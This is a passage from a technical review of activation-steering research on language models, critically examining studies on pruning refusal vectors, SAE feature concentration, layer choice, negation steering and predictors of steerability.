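| 99% | 4 | 5.5 | 19.5 |

Cheng and colleagues take the tolerance for random removal as a sign that many coordinates carry the refusal signal redundantly. It does make it unlikely that the effect sits in one or two coordinates, because random removal would often hit those. But the rest may have a duller explanation, which is that the full vector was stronger than it needed to be. The pruning method sets coordinates to zero without scaling the vector back up, so every removal also weakens the push. The share of the push that remains along the original direction is

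$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}} v_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Removing 40% of the coordinates at random leaves about 60% of the push. If the coordinates follow a bell curve around zero, removing the smallest 80% leaves about 65%, so the two headline figures, 40% and 80%, remove nearly the same share of the push. On that assumption, the first two columns of the table also roughly agree. With about 16% of the push left, after removing either 84% at random or the smallest 98%, the refusal rate is 12.5% in both. With 28% left it is 52%, and with 47% or more it is at least 97%.

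This rough calculation suggests that half the steering strength was enough for nearly the full effect. A refusal rate can't rise above 100%, so pruning barely lowers it until the surplus strength is gone. One of the trained vectors on Gemma still made the model refuse 98.5% of the requests after losing 81% of its coordinates at random, perhaps only because it was stronger to begin with. Steering with the whole vector at a lower coefficient would have distinguished redundancy among the coordinates from surplus strength.

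Removing the least influential coordinates first is more informative than removing the smallest first. Keeping the most influential coordinates gives a vector that is no longer, and usually shorter, than keeping the same number of the largest ones, yet it steered much better once pruning became severe. With 98% of the coordinates gone, the model refused 60% of the requests when the most influential coordinates were kept, compared with 12.5% when the largest were kept. Most of the dense vector's coordinates evidently contributed little to refusal, which counts against the idea that a strong direction needs its many small components. This evidence applies only to coordinates, because the experiment did not measure how many SAE features the vectors contained before or after pruning.

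In the most extreme result, a Llama vector with only 9 of its 3,072 coordinates left kept about 95% of its effect on one test of making the model refuse less. But when steered to refuse more with the same nine coordinates, the model refused only 4.5% of the harmless requests, compared with 97% with the whole vector. The number of coordinates needed therefore depends on which way one steers, even with the same vector and model.

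Pruning also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. On one large collection of texts, Gemma's perplexity (lower is better) was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the whole vector, and 20.1 after pruning removed the least influential 84% of the vector's coordinates. One possible reason is that, as with $f_1$ and $f_2$, removing coordinates adds a push on an unrelated feature. If so, the removed coordinates, which add little to refusal itself, help by cancelling such side effects.

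The three kinds of vector pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. After pruning by influence, they shared more coordinates than expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues infer that the vectors share a small subspace that produces most of the steering effect, while their other coordinates differ. But part of the overlap may come from the method. The influence score measures how sensitive the later layers are to a coordinate, and the vectors for each model all acted at the same layer. They could therefore get similar lists of influential coordinates even if the vectors had little in common. The study also covers only one behaviour, at one layer per model.

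### Feature concentration in a 35-billion-parameter model

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* reports counts of SAE features instead of coordinates. Its autonomy vector was the most concentrated of the five and worked well. Comparing it with the other four traits gives a small test of the conjecture. The effect below is the change, in standard deviations, in how many actions the model took on its own instead of asking the user, at each trait's best setting according to the paper.

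| Trait | Features for half the squared length | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 48 | 1.04 |
| Deference | 70 | 0.80 |
| Persistence | 77 | 0.28 |
| Risk calibration | 83 | 0.00 |
| Tool use | 113 | 0.39 |

The effect shrinks down the table until the last row. Its rank correlation with the number of features is −0.7, whereas the conjecture that broader vectors steer better implies a positive correlation. With only five traits, steered at four different layers, this could easily be chance.

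The paper suggests that a concentrated signal may be harder for a model to bypass. The last two rows don't fit that explanation. The vectors for risk calibration and tool use came from the same SAE at the same layer, had nearly the same length, and predicted their traits almost equally well. The risk-calibration vector was more concentrated, but it only made the model less active, while the tool-use vector made it search the web far more. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The effect here seems to depend more on which features a vector contains than on how many.

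The counts depend on how the vectors were made. The method trains a linear probe to predict the trait from SAE activations, then adds up the features' decoder directions, each multiplied by its probe weight. Training penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours spreading weight across features. If two features are near-duplicates, splitting a weight of 1 evenly between them predicts just as well and halves the penalty, from 1 to 0.5. Some of the 48 or 113 features may be there for this reason alone.

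The autonomy vector is still quite broad compared with a single token's activation. The SAE behind it represents each token's activation with at most 64 features, but covering 90% of the vector's squared length takes 228.

The experiment did not test steering with the 48 main autonomy features alone, so it doesn't show how much of the autonomy vector's effect would survive without the smaller components. Half of the squared length could account for nearly all of the effect or hardly any, depending on which features the behaviour responds to. The experiment also had no difference-in-means vector for comparison. Its most concentrated vector was also its strongest, which is a weak counterexample to the inverse relation.

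### Splitting a dense vector into working parts

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* introduces Steering Vector Dissection, which avoids the mismatch between steering vectors and ordinary SAEs by training a new SAE on differences between activations. The method matches each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from a batch of negative texts and takes the difference. The new SAE has only 16 features, with about four active at a time, and no decoder bias. Because it is trained on differences, a feature can represent a decrease in something, which an ordinary SAE can't express with a positive coefficient.

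The experimenters steered with each of the 16 directions, had language models describe the effects, and in each case kept the two to seven directions with a clear, relevant and distinct meaning. For example, one dense vector came from subtracting general answers from answers about medical research. At the deeper of two layers in Qwen2.5-7B, it yielded separate parts for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

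The experimenters measured consistency by having a judge model name the main thing that steering had added to each of 128 answers, then comparing these descriptions with one another. They scaled every vector to the same length. In seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, the descriptions were more alike, on average, for the parts than for the whole vector. In Llama-3.1-8B at the deeper layer, the average similarity was 0.143 for the medical vector and 0.406 for its four parts. In the exception, the whole vector was narrow and steered mostly towards cyberattacks.

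Several parts of the vector work, which gives limited support for its breadth, but the comparison doesn't show that the whole vector steers more strongly than its best part. A vector for cell signalling will almost certainly have a more uniform effect than one for medicine in general, but that doesn't mean its effect is stronger. The filtering also explains some of the gain in consistency, because the same filter made randomly chosen activation differences more consistent too.

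The results also don't depend on sparsity. Singular value decomposition, which finds the main perpendicular axes of variation in a set of vectors, produced parts with higher consistency in five of the eight combinations, though the parts had different meanings. An SAE with more features split the vectors more finely, so the number of parts again depends on the dictionary.

The parts of a vector can also work against one another. A vector from the second dataset, added at full length, did no better than no steering in three of four combinations of model and layer. When the experimenters removed a component that opposed the vector's intended effect and rescaled the rest to the original length, the measured effect rose about sixfold at the shallower layer in both models, though from a very low level in Llama. It changed much less at the deeper layer.

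This result is a direct counterexample to the claim that entanglement strengthens steering, because removing a component from the vector increased its effect at the same length. But that component was removed because it opposed the target. The result doesn't show whether the vector's many other components, most of them too small for anyone to have named, add to the effect or just take up part of the vector's length.

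## How steering strength changes from layer to layer

If entanglement strengthens steering, a behaviour should be easiest to steer at the layers where its vector takes the most sparse features to describe. Comparing layers can test this with the same model, behaviour and examples, but other things also change with depth, including the length of the activations, the number of layers left to process an edit, and the quality of the SAE.

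### What a proper test needs

A proper test would compute a dense vector for each of several behaviours at every layer. It would measure how many features are needed to cover, say, 90% of each vector, and how much of the vector that layer's SAE recovers. SAEs at different layers would need the same size, sparsity and training data. Each layer would need its own sweep of steering strengths, measured relative to the norm of the activations, with a score for fluency.

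Even then, a simple correlation across layers could mislead. If vectors take more features at deeper layers, and steering gets weaker there only because few layers remain, feature count and steering strength would be correlated although neither affects the other. Comparing two behaviours avoids this problem. If behaviour A takes 20 features at layer 10 and 100 at layer 20, while behaviour B takes 100 and then 20, the conjecture predicts that moving from layer 10 to layer 20 will help A relative to B. Anything that affects both behaviours equally, such as longer activations, cancels out.

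Three studies from 2026 each cover part of this topic. Nguyen and colleagues steered at many layers with both dense and sparse vectors, but did not report how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations at each layer. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reported steering results at five layers alongside a measure of how distinct languages are, but that measure does not count features. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) measured reconstruction and overlap, but replaced or removed features instead of adding them.

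### Negation in six models

Nguyen and colleagues had six models translate short sentences while steering them to add or remove a "not". For each of four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese), they computed a dense direction from 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in the negation. They added the direction only to the tokens of the source sentence, so it could affect the translation only by changing how the model processed that sentence. They counted a translation as a success only if it reversed the polarity, was in the right language, had no repetition and kept the rest of the content intact.

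The experiments steered at layers between 10% and 55% of the way through each model. Steering's success rate rose from the early to the middle layers and then fell. With the coefficient fixed at 4, the dense direction worked well across consecutive early to middle layers in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, where the range was less stable. Linear probes could distinguish negated sentences from plain ones in a much wider range of layers than steering worked in.

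For three of the models, they also built a sparse vector at each layer. They took the ten SAE features whose activity rose most on negated sentences, summed their decoder directions in proportion to that rise, and scaled the result to the length of the best dense push at that layer. These vectors worked at only a few layers, often separated by layers where they failed. At the layers that worked, they then tested features one at a time and kept the best one for each model. The percentages below are success rates for adding and for removing negation in English sentences. The dense figures come from the examples used for tuning, and the single-feature figures come from held-out examples.

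| Model | Layers where ten features worked | Dense, best layer | Dense, at the feature's layer | Single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4, 7, 14 | 99.0 / 88.0 (layer 10) | 96.9 / 86.0 (layer 4) | 96.0 / 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4, 8, 10, 12, 15 | 98.0 / 97.0 (layer 9) | 97.0 / 95.0 (layer 10) | 97.0 / 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4, 13 | 95.9 / 92.0 (layer 10) | 89.8 / 84.0 (layer 13) | 83.8 / 91.0 |

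The single features also worked on sentences other than those used to find them. On 216 longer, more natural sentences, Qwen's feature added negation more often than its dense direction did, with rates of 95.8% against 88.4% in French and 95.3% against 84.2% in Chinese. Both kinds of vector also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to choose them. At the right layer, then, the sparse vector loses little or nothing compared with the dense direction. Any support for the conjecture has to come from the other layers, where the dense direction worked and the ten features did not.

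### Why ten features work at some layers and fail at others

Nguyen and colleagues show how the dense vector relates to the sum of *all* the SAE's features. With $\delta_j$ for how much more active feature $j$ is on negated sentences,

$$\sum_j \delta_j d_j = v - (\bar e_{\text{neg}} - \bar e_{\text{pos}})$$

where $\bar e$ is the average part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A vector made of only ten features could therefore fail because the SAE misses part of what negation does to the activations. It could also fail because the ten features detect negation without producing it, or because more than ten features share the effect. Only this last explanation would support the conjecture. Steering with the full sum at every layer would help tell them apart, since an effect that returned with all the features included could not have been in the SAE's errors. The experiment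 used only the ten-feature sums and single features.

A layer's result may also have depended on whether an effective feature happened to rank in the top ten. Even at the layers where steering worked, only a small fraction of the features tested one by one strongly controlled negation, so a layer could fail because its only effective feature ranked eleventh.

The sparse vectors may have had the wrong length too, because the experimenters set their length to the one that worked best for the dense vector. The range of lengths that work can be narrow. At layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B, the dense direction added negation in 9.2% of cases with a coefficient of 2, 96.9% with 4 and 67.3% with 6. A sparse vector that works only at other lengths would appear to fail at that layer.

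The gaps between the working layers suggest that the SAEs are the main cause. In Gemma-3-4B, ten features worked at layers 4 and 7 but not at 5 or 6. If negation involved only a few features at layer 4, many at layers 5 and 6, and few again at layer 7, the model would have to reorganise it twice within three layers. The dense direction's success rate rises and falls gradually, which shows no sign of such reorganisation. But the SAEs are trained separately, so whether they contain a good negation feature can easily vary from layer to layer.

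### How much one layer carries over to the next

Poduval and colleagues measured how strongly layers depend on one another. They fitted an affine map, meaning a matrix plus a constant, that predicts the activation at one layer from the activation several layers earlier. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, such maps explained much of the variation at the later layer. An SAE trained on the full activation therefore spends part of its dictionary relearning what earlier layers already contained. Their method, ReSAE, subtracts the prediction and trains the later SAE on the remainder:

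$$r^{(m+1)} = h^{(m+1)} - \big(A_m h^{(m)} + c_m\big)$$

Here $m$ counts the selected layers. To reconstruct an activation, the method adds the prediction back.

This carry-over makes it less plausible that entanglement jumps up and down between neighbouring layers, and it means a correlation calculated over thirty layers is based on far fewer than thirty independent observations.

The results also make variance explained a less reliable measure of decomposability. On Pythia, ReSAE explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the activations, depending on sparsity, while ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90%. Yet replacing four layers' activations with reconstructions of the originals kept the model's predictions closer to normal with ReSAE at every sparsity. In Gemma-2-9B, letting each reconstruction feed into the next raised the prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAE and by 1.59 to 2.37 with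 ordinary SAEs. A layer with lower variance explained may therefore still have an SAE that captures more of what the model uses.

ReSAE's dictionaries also have less overlap. In Pythia, at one sparsity setting, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match was 0.189, against 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. If overlap made interventions stronger, ReSAE features should have less effect. Removing features gave mixed results. Removing the features tied to a concept usually changed the intended classifier more selectively with ReSAE, but ordinary SAEs usually did better at removing a misleading attribute while keeping the useful information. Adding features could give different results.

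### Longer activations

Activations tend to get longer with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream. If each layer added an update of the same length, perpendicular to everything before it, the length after $l$ layers would grow as $\sqrt l$, so it would double between layers 4 and 16. Each attention or MLP part rescales the stream before reading it, so a better measure of the push than its absolute length is

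$$\frac{\alpha\|v\|}{\|h\|}$$

A steering vector of length 5 is 10% as long as an activation of length 50 at an earlier layer, but only 2.5% as long as one of length 200 at a later layer. Steering with the same coefficient at both layers may look weaker at the later layer for this reason alone.

The growth in activation length across layers affects dense and sparse vectors differently. A dense vector is a difference between activations, so it usually gets longer as they do. Suppose activations have length 50 at one layer and 200 at a later one, and the dense vector is 10% as long as the activation at each. Its length goes from 5 to 20, and a coefficient of 1 gives a 10% push at both layers. SAE decoder directions usually have length 1 at every layer, so a coefficient of 5 gives a 10% push at the first layer and 2.5% at the second. A sweep with fixed coefficients could therefore make dense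 steering look equally effective across layers and sparse steering look weaker with depth, even if both were equally good at the same relative strength.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by matching lengths at each layer, but in the Gemma models, vectors of equal length may still steer with different strengths. A single coordinate held 85% to 93% of the squared length of the negation vectors in Gemma-3-4B, and a similar share in the 12-billion-parameter model. Setting it to zero and rescaling the vector to its old length changed success rates by half a point on average, so this coordinate apparently has nothing to do with negation. If it holds 90% of the squared length, the rest of the vector has $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the total length. A sparse feature of the same total length with no component on that coordinate would then push about three times as hard on the other coordinates.

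This could have helped the sparse vectors in Gemma or, at some layers, made them overshoot. It is hard to tell which, because the rescaling test should itself have roughly tripled the useful part of the dense push. Judging by the narrow range at layer 4, that increase should have caused damage, so layer 10, where the test was run, must tolerate much stronger pushes. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B have no such dominant coordinate, yet ten-feature steering was uneven in those models too.

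### Layers left to process the change

An early edit passes through many more layers, which can develop its effect or correct it. A late edit may be enough to promote a particular word directly, but few layers remain to turn a change of meaning into a different sentence. Steering could therefore be strongest in the middle layers even if entanglement were the same in every layer.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, found that the best layer also depends on how hard one pushes. They traced related SAE features through the layers of Gemma-2-2B by matching decoder directions, then tried to stop the model writing about scientific concepts. Their edit multiplies the contribution of the chosen features by $r$:

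$$h' = h + (r-1)\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Setting $r$ to 0 removes the features, and a negative $r$ pushes them in the opposite direction. They tried values of $r$ down to −64 and scored each result by multiplying how much the topic disappeared by how coherent the text was. Stronger edits worked best in earlier layers. They suggest that removing a topic early lets later layers recover general language skills.

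The layer that works best at one steering strength may therefore not be the best at another, even though the SAE features at each layer are the same. The scoring may also change which layer looks best. AxBench and the later rerun of its SAE features ranked the two layers of Gemma-2-9B in opposite orders.

Laptev and colleagues also edited all layers up to a given point instead of just one. Over a range of strengths, this suppressed a topic better than single-layer edits did. When used to introduce a topic, it made the topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent. Several edits add up to a larger intervention, so the advantage may not come from reaching more kinds of features.

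### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

Most layer sweeps compute a vector at a layer and add it at the same layer. If steering works best at layer 15, the activations there may have given the best vector, or the layers after 15 may respond most to any suitable vector. Adding one vector from layer 10 at layers 10, 15 and 20 would keep the direction fixed and test only how the later layers respond. The number of SAE features needed to represent that vector could still differ between layers, because each layer has its own SAE.

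Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied the source layer and the injection layer separately, trying four of each in each of three models. They tested twenty behaviours, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. But their comparisons use the best score over the whole grid, so we can't tell from them whether success depended more on the source layer or the injection layer.

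The experimenters' main finding was that vectors taken from the last token of a prompt, just before the model starts answering, steered better than vectors averaged over finished answers that showed the behaviour. The average success rates were 47.6% and 19.8%. Last-token vectors still did better when the experimenters chose the layers and strength on separate questions. A layer sweep that reads activations at a poor position could therefore miss a layer that would steer well with a better vector.

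Ye and colleagues improved the vectors further by removing content unrelated to the behaviour. For each prompt, they made a second one with the same final question and opening words but no instruction or examples showing the behaviour, and subtracted its activation from the original's. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 28.8% to 86.3%, compared with 60.1% when subtracting ordinary negative examples. The amount of unrelated content in a vector may well vary by layer. Removing it here made steering much stronger, which suggests that the extra content was not helping.

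### Choosing layers by how far languages differ

Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to predict the best layers for changing a model's output language. At each layer, they computed a difference-in-means vector for each language against all the others. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of vectors. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix, their two scores are

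$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s = 1-f$$

Layers were chosen where multilinguality, $f$, and separability, $s$, are both close to 0.5. At 0.5, one axis accounts for half of the variation among the standardised language vectors. This criterion gave layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B and the region from layer 13 to layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B.

They interpret a high $f$ as a sign of structure that all the languages share, but the way the vectors are built makes this doubtful. Each vector compares one language with the rest, so if every language contributes the same amount of text, the vectors sum to zero and can't all point the same way. In that case, a high $f$ means the languages lie mostly along one line, with some towards each end. Neither score measures breadth or the overlap between SAE features.

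To test the chosen layers, they prompted the models to translate English sentences into one language while steering them towards another. The steering vectors were differences between average SAE activations. They used their own SAEs, trained on 21 languages, and the public Gemma Scope SAEs. The table gives the percentage of Gemma-2-9B's outputs in the intended language and the translation quality on COMET, an automatic measure where higher is better.

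| Layer | Language, own SAE | Language, Gemma Scope | COMET, own SAE | COMET, Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 | 74.39 | 4.07 | 49.61 |
| 14 | 54.38 | 45.04 | 73.55 | 61.79 |
| 23 | 24.33 | 25.26 | 58.23 | 44.24 |
| 32 | 17.12 | 30.43 | 47.36 | 52.00 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 9.28 | 13.34 |

Layer 14 gave the best translations with both SAEs, as predicted. But the rule had chosen two of the five tested layers, so one of them would be the best 40% of the time by chance. The prediction for layer 23 was less accurate, since Gemma Scope scored higher at layer 32 on both measures.

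At layer 6, almost no output was in the intended language with one SAE, while nearly three quarters was with the other. The model and the layer were the same, so the difference must come from the SAEs and the vectors built from them. This result is hard to reconcile with Al Ghussin and colleagues' conclusion that the best depth is a property of the model and not of a particular SAE.

They also used a single coefficient per model, 100 for Gemma and 5 for Llama, across all layers and SAEs. The length of the added vector depends on the scale of the SAE's activations, so steering strength could differ a great deal between rows and columns of the table. Strength may help explain why steering with the public Llama Scope SAEs produced the intended language in less than 3% of outputs at every layer tested. Nguyen and colleagues found their Llama negation feature in the same collection, at layer 13,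 and steered well with it after matching its length to that of the dense vector. Another possible reason for the low rate is that Llama Scope's mostly English training data left it with poor features for other languages.

The best layer for the same vectors also depended on the task. When Al Ghussin and colleagues steered Llama towards a language other than the prompt's, translation quality improved most around the predicted layers, but when they steered towards the prompt's own language, the improvement kept growing with depth. In Gemma, steering towards the prompt's own language worked better at earlier layers. A vector's breadth and the overlap between its features are the same in both tasks, so neither can explain why the best layer changes.

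None of these layer patterns can be attributed to entanglement. The strongest candidate is the failure of ten features at layers where dense negation steering worked, but that failure starts and stops from layer to layer, which fits differences between SAEs better than changes in the model. These studies don't refute the conjecture either, because none of them counted how many features are needed to represent its dense vectors at each layer.

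## Whether less separable features are easier to steer

The conjecture also implies that features that are hard to tell apart should be easier to steer than distinct ones. Researchers have correlated steering with separability in several studies, but "separable" means something different in each. It can mean that a short description predicts when a feature fires, that a feature's direction lies far from those of other features, or that the examples used to build a dense vector fall into two distinct groups. A feature can have a precise description and still have many close neighbours, so a result about one of these properties is weak evidence about the others.

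### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and compared how interpretable their features were with how well they steered. They trained 30 SAEs on one middle layer of each of three models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, and each SAE had about 16,000 features. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

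The interpretability test used a judge model, which read 15 short passages with a feature's activating tokens marked and wrote a description of the feature. Using only this description, it predicted which of 14 other passages would activate the feature. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 100 features per SAE. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so for a rare feature, a judge that always predicted "inactive" would get about 71%. The steering scores follow AxBench's procedure but use six steering strengths instead of 14.

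They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which looks at every pair of SAEs. A pair is concordant if the more interpretable SAE also steers better, and discordant if it steers worse. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

so it is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. (The version in the paper, $\tau_b$, also corrects for ties.) Over the 4,005 pairs, the coefficient was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. That means about 65% of the pairs were concordant.

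If interpretability and steering were inversely related in general, most pairs would be discordant and the coefficient would be negative, so even a weak positive coefficient contradicts that relation. But a positive coefficient doesn't show that interpretability makes features steer better. The sparser SAEs tended to be more interpretable, and if sparsity also helps steering for some other reason, that alone would produce a positive coefficient. Among SAEs of equal sparsity, the coefficient averaged only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero.

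| Active features per token | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

The link seems to hold mainly for sparse SAEs. But each row covers only 15 SAEs across three models, and only the first value is clearly different from zero. The negative values could easily be due to chance.

The study also compares whole SAEs rather than individual features. SAEs with clearer features could steer better on average even if the clearest features within each SAE steered worst. The interpretability score doesn't measure breadth or overlap. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that whatever is easy to interpret steers weakly, but a version of the conjecture about the number of features in a vector could still be true.

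### Selecting features by token confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because many SAE features hardly steer at all. To find those that do, they measured how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. If $p_{(1)},\dots,p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities,

$$C_k = -\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}}$$

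Lower values of $C_k$ mean more confidence. The experimenters used the prompt "From my experience,", an amplification factor of 10 and $k=1$. With $k=1$, $C_k$ is the negative logarithm of the highest probability. $\Delta C_1$ is −1.39 if amplifying a feature raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if amplifying it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.05. Features are ranked by the absolute size of the change, so these two would count as equally promising.

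Unlike the output score, this criterion ignores which token becomes more likely. A feature that made the model just as sure of a completely different word would get a score of zero. Even so, it selected features that steered better on average:

| Model | No selection | Output score | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
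| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but these averages imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Perhaps the abstract's figure averages the percentage gains of individual SAEs. The comparison seems to favour the new criterion, because for each SAE the experimenters chose the number of features that steered best under that criterion, then used the same number for the output score. As with the earlier output-score filter, dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average.

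The paper reports that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection, with a coefficient of −0.069 (interval −0.20 to 0.07). It concludes that for the most effective features, interpretability is at best irrelevant and may even be harmful.

That conclusion is too strong, because the second coefficient uses each SAE's percentage gain over its own score before selection, not its steering score after selection. Suppose SAE A improves from 0.10 to 0.25 and SAE B from 0.20 to 0.40. B steers better both before and after selection, but A gains 150% and B only 100%. If B is also more interpretable, then the more interpretable SAE has the higher steering scores but the smaller gain. Since the more interpretable SAEs tended to start from higher scores, the coefficient could be near zero for the gains and still be positive for the final scores.

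The correlation between interpretability and the final scores could also shrink for a statistical reason. If selection keeps only features that steer well, their scores vary less, which leaves less variation for interpretability to predict. Selection may therefore weaken the positive correlation, but there is no good evidence here that it reverses it.

### Crowded features

The best evidence that entanglement makes steering easier comes from Khan and colleagues, whose study of refusal features measured overlap directly. For a feature with decoder direction $d_f$, they computed the highest cosine similarity to any other feature and the average over its 50 nearest neighbours, $N_{50}(f)$:

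$$\text{maximum} = \max_{g\neq f}\cos(d_f,d_g), \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g\in N_{50}(f)}\cos(d_f,d_g)$$

Both measures are computed from the SAE's weights, without running the model. The researchers then correlated them with the coefficient each feature needed to raise refusals by ten points, trying values from 0.25 to 20. A negative correlation means crowded features are easier to steer.

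The table gives the rank correlations for density. Some features never reached the ten-point threshold at any coefficient, and the last column includes them.

| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.125 | −0.149 |
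| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | about 0 | +0.275 |

Maximum similarity gave similar results, and on Llama it reached −0.266 at layer 15.

The last column is evidence against the idea that isolation makes features hard to steer. Including the features that never reached the threshold usually weakened the correlation, and at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, including all 27 of them cut it by more than half. If isolation made features hard to steer, these features should be among the most isolated, and including them should strengthen the correlation.

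On Qwen, the unresponsive features were the more crowded ones. Khan and colleagues reasonably describe this as geometry predicting whether a feature can be steered at all, but the relationship is the reverse of the one on Gemma. They attribute the difference mainly to the SAE's training method, BatchTopK. But the Llama SAE was trained with the same method and gave negative correlations, so the method can't be the whole explanation. The Qwen SAE's training also filtered out some unusually large activations, which may matter more.

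Even where the correlation is strong, it only ranks features roughly. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 responsive features needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5, so there was little variation to rank. The geometry explained almost nothing about the size of the coefficient. It was better at distinguishing features that needed at most 3 from those that needed more. Using it to choose between one feature from each group would give the easier one 82% of the time in the best case and 61% in the worst.

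Crowding can't directly make a feature easier to steer, because steering adds only $\alpha d_f$ to the residual stream and doesn't involve the feature's neighbours in the SAE's dictionary. Deleting all 50 neighbours from the dictionary would leave the steered model's output unchanged. Crowding must therefore be a sign of some other property of the direction. Later layers may respond strongly to that region of the activation space, or the SAE may have split refusal into many similar features, so that a crowded feature is one that points close to the main refusal direction.

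A comparison between two dictionaries fits this reading. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 features raised the average density from 0.19 to 0.32, but the responsive features in both dictionaries needed the same average coefficient, 3.39. If crowding itself made steering easier, the average coefficient should have fallen. Khan and colleagues infer that crowding matters relative to the rest of the dictionary, as one would expect if it were a marker.

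A better test would compare features that are equally aligned with the refusal direction but differ in how crowded they are. If the more crowded features still needed less steering, alignment with refusal couldn't explain the correlation. The experiments don't include this comparison.

The way they measured refusal may also have contributed. They searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which gave few false alarms but caught only 57.5% of the refusals an independent judge found. The researchers argue that these misses probably hide part of the true correlation, but the misses aren't random, because the search favours features that produce stock phrases. If those features also cluster in the dictionary, the search would create part of the correlation. Overlap may still help because later layers respond to several of the neighbouring directions, as in the earlier linear calculation, but decoder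 geometry is only indirect evidence of that.

### Separation between contrasting examples

For dense vectors, cleaner examples go with better steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* computed CAA vectors for 38 multiple-choice datasets in six models. It defines steerability as a slope, namely how much the target answer gains on its opposite, in the model's raw output scores, for each unit of the multiplier. One of its predictors is a signal-to-noise ratio,

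$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the denominator adds up the variances of the positive and the negative activations over all coordinates. Another predictor is the average cosine similarity between $v$ and the individual differences it averages. Across the models, the correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 for the SNR and from 0.63 to 0.82 for the cosine. Controlling for layer or for dataset left the correlation for the SNR at 0.74, so differences in depth don't explain it.

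Braun found the same pattern with 36 datasets at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Besides the average cosine, he projected the activations onto the steering direction and measured the gap between the two groups in units of their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_+^2+s_-^2)}}$$

where $m$ is a group's mean and $s^2$ its variance. For behaviours that steered well, the two groups hardly overlapped. For behaviours that steered badly, they overlapped a lot.

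Some of this correlation is built into the method, because vectors from consistent examples are longer. If all the individual differences have length $L$, their average cosine with $v$ is $\|v\|/L$. Two differences of length 10 average to a vector of length 10 if they point the same way, but only 7.1 if they are perpendicular. Both studies used vectors at their original length, so the same multiplier changed the activations more for the consistent dataset. The SNR also contains $\|v\|^2$. But when *Signatures of Steerability* tested $\|v\|^2$ alone on the personality datasets, it predicted steerability less well than the full ratio in five of the six models, so the noise matters too.

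Braun also counted the test questions on which steering moved the model away from the target behaviour. This measure is less sensitive to the vector's length, because a longer vector shouldn't turn a shift away from the behaviour into a shift towards it, at least for moderate pushes. Steering had the wrong effect on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% of those in each dataset. Datasets with more consistent differences and better-separated groups had fewer of these failures, so consistency seems to predict the quality of the vector's direction as well as its length.

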